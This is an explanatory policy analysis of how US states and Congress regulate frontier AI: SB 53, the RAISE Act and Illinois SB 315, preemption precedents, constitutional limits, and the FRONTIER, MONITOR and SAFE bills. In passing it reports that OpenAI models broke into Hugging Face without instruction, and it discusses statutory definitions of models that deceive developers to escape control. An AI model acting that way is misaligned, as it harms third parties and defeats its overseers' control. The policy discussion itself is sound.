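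Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, found this incoherent. Congress had excluded the states because they lacked technical expertise, and now a jury with even less expertise could impose a heavy penalty on a company for safety procedures it considered inadequate. His complaint has some merit, but a jury assesses an injury that has already happened, which is easier than deciding in advance how to run a plant. Congress had also given injured people no federal remedy, so state law was their only recourse.

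State law helped nuclear workers in another way. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a laboratory technician, Vera English, to bring a state claim against General Electric, which she accused of retaliating against her for reporting safety violations. The Court reasoned that the state law was not motivated by nuclear safety and did not affect safety decisions directly enough to be preempted.

Congress limited how much victims of a nuclear accident could collect. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator could be required to carry up to $60 million in private coverage, the government would pay the next $500 million, and nobody would owe more than that total for a single accident. The Act made some compensation more certain, but victims would bear any losses above that total unless Congress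 chose to help them. It also gave operators less financial reason to prevent the largest accidents.

If its critics are right, the single regulator of nuclear power failed in two opposite ways. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as police it, which gave it a reason to be lenient, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over safety, is too strict. It approved no new reactors for construction between 1979 and 2011. In 2024 Congress told it to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

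That gap may have had causes other than the NRC. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and many companies canceled their orders. Without a second regulator for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the NRC contributed. Supporters of exclusive control rarely mention that a country with only one set of rules has trouble finding out whether they are too strict.

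The states' position has hardly changed. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2023) confirms that they may regulate need, reliability and cost but not radiation safety.

The argument from expertise was stronger for nuclear power than it is for AI. The federal government had invented the technology and held a monopoly on it until 1954, so nearly everyone who understood reactors had worked for the government or with its permission. Private companies invented frontier AI, and the government's testers depend on their cooperation. Reactors are also easier to inspect, because they stay where they were built and need fuel that inspectors can count, whereas inspectors cannot monitor every copy of an AI model.

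### When Congress has overridden the states

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually overridden state laws on new technology for one of three purposes. It wanted to keep conflicting rules from splitting up a national industry, as with cars; to restrain a single state, as with Vermont; or to use federal expertise, as with nuclear power. The cigarette law's stated purpose was the first, to avoid "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" regulations, but the companies also wanted a weaker warning.

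The finding most relevant to AI is that Congress seldom removes state rules without replacing them with federal ones. It supplied a replacement in all four of the cases above in which it acted. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 had little precedent because it included no replacement.

The closest precedent is probably the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state price rules while Congress was cutting back federal ones. By then, federal officials had regulated fares for forty years, and Congress had concluded from that experience that competition would work better. Congress also kept the federal safety rules for aircraft in force. Although the act is a good precedent for deregulating a business that the government understands, it is a poor one for barring states from regulating a new danger that no federal law addresses.

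Federal rules can still be worse than the state rules they replace. The federal rules for cigarettes and genetically modified food were weaker, while those for nutrition labels turned out better. When many states were considering their own nutrition labeling laws in the late 1980s, food manufacturers asked Congress for a single standard. State leaders feared that it would be weak and that distant officials would not enforce it. Congress addressed both fears by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change, and the first Bush administration, which had doubted the need for preemption, came to support it.

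Fu and Phillips-Robins also found that Congress is most likely to reach a compromise after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before states are used to regulating the issue themselves. Warnings on smokeless tobacco followed this pattern. Massachusetts passed a law requiring them in 1985, and by January 1986, 26 states had passed one. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* describes how this pushed manufacturers to negotiate a federal label that would replace the state ones. Frontier AI has not reached that point, because only three states have laws and the main duties in those laws match.

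Even then, Congress has rarely taken over a whole subject. It let states keep their economic powers over nuclear plants and let people keep suing under state law. States could still ban smoking in public places and cigarette sales to minors. Congress has also tended to adjust the division of power between federal and state governments later, as it did with radioactive air pollution.

These patterns rest on few cases. Congress acted in four of the five and provided a replacement each time. Even if those four were a random sample, that record would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with Congress providing a replacement only 47 percent of the time. The sample is also far from random, because people remember the fights that reached Congress and forget the many subjects on which states passed different laws and nobody in Washington minded. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the five that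 Congress left alone, so the list makes federal intervention look more common than it is.

The list also contains no technology that killed a very large number of Americans in a single event. Smoking has killed far more people than any nuclear accident, but over decades, which gave researchers time to count the deaths and legislators time to correct bad laws. If an AI system caused a sudden catastrophe, neither the federal government nor the states would have that time.

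## If a state acts

A state legislator who wants a frontier AI law has three to copy from. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

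Only California's law is in force so far. It took effect at the start of 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois won't require safety plans and audits until a year after that.

### What the three laws require

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers," which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models had passed that computing threshold, including ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected other major developers to cross it soon. Smaller companies that train such models need only publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

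The main duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework," a safety plan that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does next, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it manages models that only its own staff use. None of the laws defines how much danger is too much. Each company chooses its own limits, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its plan. The law firm Akerman compares this to federal securities law, which lets a company sell risky shares as long as it describes the risks.

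With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. The internal models matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

The table compares the laws using the texts of California's *SB 53* (as copied by GovBuddy), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

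| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for safety plans and audits |
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
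| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control | The same | The same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
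| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Power to write rules | Almost none | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and add reporting duties | Almost none |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and they are small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties at least ten times as large. A company may worry more about the publicity, or about strengthening lawsuits against it under other laws, which all three statutes leave in place.

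According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's legislature added a compulsory audit to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped its audit requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement. The auditor will see unredacted documents and report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

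### How far the laws conflict

Opponents of state regulation often say that companies face a "patchwork" of state laws. Lawyers who advise those companies disagree about how much the frontier laws differ. Wiley calls New York's law "another unique state standard," while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized." They disagree partly because "patchwork" can refer to different sets of laws. Levi and colleagues use it for state AI laws in general, including rules on chatbots and hiring. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that California and New York require identical safety plans and transparency reports.

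A developer could comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule wherever they differ, because none of them forbids a step that another requires. It would write one safety plan in the detail New York requires, report each incident to all three states within 72 hours and hire an auditor for Illinois. It would also file ownership statements with New York every two years and with Illinois every year, and pay its share of what both states spend running their programs.

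The state laws could still diverge. New York's new office may add duties that the other states don't have. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions in the state's law, and Michigan and Massachusetts are considering frontier bills. But lowering California's computing threshold would only bring more companies under its law. The laws would really conflict only if a state regulated which models companies may release.

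All three laws let a state accept federal rules in place of some or all of its own. In California and New York, a company could satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act, but only if the federal rule required comparable audits. No state accepts a report filed with another state. A fourth state could reduce the paperwork, and give up almost nothing, by accepting the report a company files in New York or Illinois.

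California and Illinois also bar their local governments from regulating the catastrophic risks of frontier models, presumably for the same reason that companies want Congress to restrain the states.

### How California's law has worked

The evidence comes from one law that has been in effect for eleven months, and much of it is secret. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary of them is due in January 2027. Nobody outside the government and the companies yet knows how many incidents developers have reported or whether the reports were useful.

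According to the law's own findings, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so not every plan now on a company's website is a result of the law. The law turned these promises into legal duties and extended those duties to companies that had published less.

The summer of 2026 exposed a serious gap. As Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The reason is in the definition of a "critical safety incident," which lists four kinds of event:

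- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind might have applied, but it requires the model to deceive its developer, and these models were attacking another company. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the break-in, because it required reports when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm followed.

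The other two states copied California's definition, so a similar break-in in 2027 could go unreported there too. New York's office could fix this by writing a rule, but California and Illinois would have to amend their statutes. This is the best argument so far for letting an agency write rules, because nobody drafting the law in 2025 had seen an incident like this one.

OpenAI itself asked for an amendment in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring would help a developer notice such an event, but the state would also need to hear about it. A legislature could add this to the definition:

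> "Critical safety incident" also means an event in which a frontier model, without any person's instruction, gets past a security control and enters a computer system whose owner has not consented. The definition applies whether or not the developer was training or testing the model, and whether or not anyone suffered harm.

The definition's words about instructions exclude ordinary crimes in which a customer uses a model to hack somebody. Without those words, a developer might have to report thousands of cases a year. The definition would miss failed attempts, such as the attack that an open-source project's maintainer stopped.

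### Vague plans and friendly auditors

As Bullock's example of xAI suggests, the laws reward vague safety plans, because a state can penalize a company for breaking a promise but not for making a vague one. New York's requirement to describe the plan "in detail" should help a little, especially if the new office defines that phrase. A legislature could also require each plan to name the tests the company runs, the results that would make the company act and the action it would take. The legislature wouldn't have to decide which results are acceptable.

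California also has no regular way to find out whether a company follows its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

The Illinois audit is meant to fill this gap, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* notes that it checks only whether a company followed its own plan. It does not check whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards are good enough. The center supports the law and argues that this limit is justified because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. But a company with a vague plan will pass easily. For example, if the plan promises to "consider" outside testing, an auditor need only find that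 the company discussed it at a meeting.

Bullock also doubted that auditors whom the developers choose and pay would be strict. The Illinois law forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result, but a company can still replace a strict auditor the next year. The state could prevent this by assigning the auditors and billing the developers. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running the program, so it would not need a new way to collect the money.

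Whistleblowers are the other check on a company's claims. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its special protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers only reports of lawbreaking.

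Illinois copied this narrow definition, but it matters less there because the state's general law already protects any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labor law gives employees similar general protection. Drafters should therefore read their own state's whistleblower law before copying California's.

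### Interstate commerce

A state law must also comply with the US Constitution, which limits states in ways that it doesn't limit Congress. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. They argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their suit, rejecting the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects in other states. It said the main concern is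 discrimination against outsiders.

*Ross* helps the frontier laws a great deal, because they apply equally to a developer in San Francisco and one in Seattle. It also makes it hard to argue that California may not influence what a company does elsewhere. But under an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone equally is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In *Ross*, five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against the benefits. The farmers lost because only four justices held both views.

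A disclosure law for very large companies should survive a challenge under *Pike* because it costs them little. A state's ban on releasing a model would be at greater risk of being struck down. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally drive from one state to the other without changing its mudguards. If two states set contradictory standards for an AI model's behavior, its developer could make a similar complaint.

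Drafters should copy the provision that limits New York's law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. California's law has no such provision, so a company could argue that it covers a model that a Texas firm trains and uses only in Texas. A court would probably read the law more narrowly, but adding one sentence would prevent the argument.

New York makes a minor mistake by exempting academic research only at universities "in New York state." A university in New Jersey doing the same work gets no exemption, and this is the kind of discrimination courts dislike most. It hardly matters now, because universities can't afford to train models of this size, but exempting all universities would remove the problem.

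### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them, and nearly everything the frontier laws require is some form of speech.

Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes a business disclose facts about its own products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, and not too burdensome. They are much stricter about laws that make a company give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, reasoning that the companies had to take positions on controversial subjects.

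A developer's assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe is more like an opinion than a list of tests is, and a company might compare it with the reports in *X Corp.* The state could answer that a model's ability to break into a power company is not a political viewpoint. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so the state doesn't force it to adopt anyone else's view of the danger.

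The evidence for a risk matters more here than for ordinary economic laws, which can rest on "rational speculation." In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court said that even a compelled disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical." A state could easily meet this standard for cyberattacks. For the risk of a system that nobody can stop, it would have to rely on the smaller incidents of 2026 and argue that they could become larger. A court that applied a stricter test could strike down the law because the evidence is thin. A legislature can prepare by putting the incidents and test results in the law's findings, so that judges don't have to guess what it had in mind. California's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but only as a "concern."

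Rules about releasing models raise the separate question of whether a model is speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for releases if it has proper procedures. They think a government order to keep AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

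These predictions rest on little precedent. The best-known case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software in the 1990s without an export license. Judges ruled that his source code was speech, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion and never issued a final one. Mark and Scher write mainly about federal rules, but the same limits apply to the states.

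### Foreign affairs and national security

The Constitution leaves foreign policy to the federal government. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California disclosure law for interfering with that policy, even though no act of Congress forbade the law. The California law required insurers that did business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors collect on them. The president had agreed with Germany to settle these claims through a fund and voluntary cooperation, and the Court held that California's tougher approach undermined the agreement.

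A president who wanted to stop a state AI law might therefore try to use an agreement with a foreign government. If the United States and another country agreed to keep reports of AI incidents secret, a state that published them could lose in court. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court limited this power, holding that President Bush could not make Texas courts obey an international ruling merely by issuing a memorandum. A general preference for light regulation to compete with China would be a much weaker basis for overriding a state law than the agreement with Germany was.

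A subject does not become exclusively federal just because it affects national security. States regulate explosives and can prosecute terrorists for murder. But states should avoid making their own foreign policy, for example by banning models from a particular country, and should not require companies to reveal federal secrets. The three laws let developers redact information to protect national security and exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

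### What the executive branch can do

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, relies on lawsuits, federal money and federal agencies to restrain state AI laws.

The Justice Department's task force can sue a state, but it would have to rely on arguments like the ones above. The department's most visible success came in Colorado, where legislators replaced the state's AI law soon after the department joined xAI's suit, though Governor Polis had long wanted changes. By early December 2026, no court had struck down any of the three frontier laws.

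The order also threatens to withhold broadband money from states. Congress may attach conditions to federal grants, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But the conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not so severe that states have no real choice. In 2012 the Court ruled that a threat to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding was too severe.

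The threat to broadband money is less severe than that. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Missouri could have lost $900 million by passing a broad bill on AI liability. This is less than 2 percent of what the state spends in a year. Missouri's better argument would be that Congress never made the money depend on AI policy. Congress created the program in 2021 to extend internet access, and a president generally can't add conditions that Congress did not authorize.

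But a state may give in even if it would probably win in court. A 10 percent chance of losing $900 million is an expected loss of $90 million. A legislator who expects an AI law to do modest good may reasonably decide it isn't worth the risk, especially when rural residents are waiting for the internet connections.

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, the narrower job of explaining when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." In July 2026, the commission proposed a policy statement, which would explain how it reads the law but wouldn't bind courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its labeling rules overrode state lawsuits. The FTC's theory also has little to do with the frontier laws, since they don't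 specify what models must say.

The order's request to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is more relevant. It asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and disclosure is what the three frontier laws require. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and has never clearly given it power over AI developers. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not bar states from regulating broadband where it had said it lacked the power to do so itself. An AI standard would face the same difficulty.

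### White House pressure on state legislatures

The administration has achieved more by talking to state legislators than by suing states. It needs no legal authority to talk to them, and if a legislature drops a bill, courts have nothing to review.

MultiState reports that Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, promoted his bill on frontier models and companion chatbots to a Senate committee on March 24, 2026, and told members about families that chatbots had harmed. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed everything about frontier models. The chatbot rules stayed in because the executive order makes an exception for child safety. Frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed under federal pressure.

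These states and Missouri all have Republican governors. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the executive order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law seven months after it. The pressure seems to work mainly on politicians in the president's party who have reason to want his support. It has affected which states have frontier laws more than whether developers must obey one, because a company that sells its models nationwide still has to comply with California's.

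In Tennessee, Yager put chatbot rules and frontier provisions in one bill, which let him save the chatbot rules by giving up the frontier provisions. A legislator in a Republican state who cares most about catastrophic risk might do better to put the frontier provisions in a separate bill, since those are what the White House will ask to remove. A separate bill may fail, but legislators would at least have to vote on it.

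## If Congress acts

When Congress writes a frontier AI law, it has to decide what happens to state laws, whereas a state legislature can ignore other states' laws. Congress must also decide what developers have to do, who enforces the law and how long it lasts. The first major proposal, in 2025, would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them. The leading bills in December 2026 would set federal duties and leave stronger state laws in force.

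### From a moratorium to a floor

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to Bullock, its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause," shortened it to five years, exempted laws that don't single out AI and tied it to new broadband money. The Senate still removed it, by 99 votes to 1. An attempt that November to put preemption into the annual defense bill also failed.

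Bullock argues that if Congress had barred states from regulating electricity soon after it reached the first American homes in the 1880s, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. This is a good argument against barring all state AI laws, since many of them concern local matters. It is a weaker argument against barring only state laws on frontier models, because the risks those laws address, such as a model escaping, are not local.

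The White House tried again on March 20, 2026, with a framework for Congress to turn into law. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, along with zoning and rules for their own use of AI. The White House opposed creating a federal body to write AI rules and relied instead on existing regulators and industry standards. No existing regulator is in charge of models that escape their developers, so the framework offered little to replace the state frontier laws.

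In June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers would be exempt for three years from state laws on how they build models. In return, they would take on similar federal duties and be reviewed every six months by federally licensed auditors. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year.

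Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American unions) and several consumer groups attacked its preemption of state laws. Bullock thought the draft's federal framework was the best anyone had proposed, but he also thought its preemption was so broad that passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good.

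Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override state duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." His praise appears in the office's collection of endorsements, *What They’re Saying*, but it carries some weight because he had opposed the June draft.

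On November 19 Trahan announced a revision that would make the bill's standards a minimum instead of a maximum, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than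 $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

Several of these provisions would fix problems in the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety plans, so a company could no longer comply with a vague one. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that published its plan a year late could owe $365 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. State attorneys general could also sue, although a federal suit over the same violation would take priority.

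The bill also counts any "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, whereas California counts it only if someone is killed or hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, and OpenAI could have argued that it never lost the ability to shut its models down. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm.

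The verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. No state has adopted this standard, which is the cost-benefit test again, with all its difficulties. Suppose a model would bring $150 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of killing a million people. At the official value of a life, the expected loss is $142 billion, so a verifier who simply multiplied would have to approve the model. Two honest verifiers with different estimates of that chance could also reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

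An unfavorable report might also have few consequences. The company must describe how it will respond, and the verifier must say whether the response is adequate, but the bill itself does not require the company to follow the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but courts might doubt that Congress had delegated such an important power in a single line. The verifier would have to refer the company to the Secretary of Commerce only if the danger were imminent. The Secretary could then halt the model.

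The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This is a mistake, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The Under Secretary could exempt models that turned out to be harmless but could not add a dangerous one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

### Halting a model

The federal government has already forced an AI model off the market without a statute on frontier AI. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews, in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals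 access to Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw it for all users.

The controls were brief, but officials have kept up the pressure on developers since. Tam, in *United States*, still describes the federal approach as largely voluntary, citing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yet the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues think a bill requiring government approval for each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product may not feel free to refuse a request.

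The FRONTIER Act would replace this ad hoc approach with a set procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," first by a provisional order lasting at most 45 days and then by a final order lasting 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. If the June order had been a provisional order under this bill, Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing and would have received a decision within 30 days of its request. Without a final order, the suspension would have ended by July 27. The Secretary would have had to disclose the information behind the suspension and show that the evidence was adequate.

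This is much fairer to the company, but a court generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks without a judge reviewing the order. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, up to ten years in prison.

The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that wording, a president who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, could argue that the export laws still applied. Drafters who want to prevent another June order should specify the forbidden action, such as taking a model away from the American public, as well as the forbidden reason.

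Anthropic has proposed making such orders harder to issue. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

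In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He has a point, since the government didn't need a judge to issue its June order. But that order is also a good argument for involving a judge, and judges can act within hours when they have to. The draft's worst feature is that it would prevent every other agency from acting even if the Commerce Department did nothing.

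On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it would require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

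Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Amodei thinks a ban is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build such systems first. A waiting period, like any pause, helps only if people learn something during it. Sixty days may be enough to run existing tests but not to develop better ones.

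### Three bills and a new Congress

By early December there were three serious frontier AI bills, including Trahan's. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act, and published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and later a discussion draft. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and Broadband Breakfast for the status of Trahan's bill.

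| | FRONTIER Act (November revision) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models or safeguards | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before each release | Yes |
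| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other main features | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | A full licensing system | Liability for unintended actions against third parties, and limits on how fast abilities may grow |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Status in December 2026 | July version in committee, revision announced | Introduced | Discussion draft |

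MONITOR and SAFE, like any licensing system, depend on good tests. The tests for biological weapons and loss of control are still poor, so an agency that had to approve or reject every model now would often be guessing.

SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Its liability rule requires less evidence, because a developer would have to pay for the damage if its model broke into another company, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

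Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after passage, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, its main duties would start in January 2029. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Part of it is hard to avoid, since the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards, but reporting duties could start much sooner.

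Another bipartisan bill, the American AI Security Act, would put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of reviewing models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, and developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but if the NSA were overloaded, developers could release dangerous models before it finished reviewing them.

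LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for July's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and shows the bill waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That bill and every other pending bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

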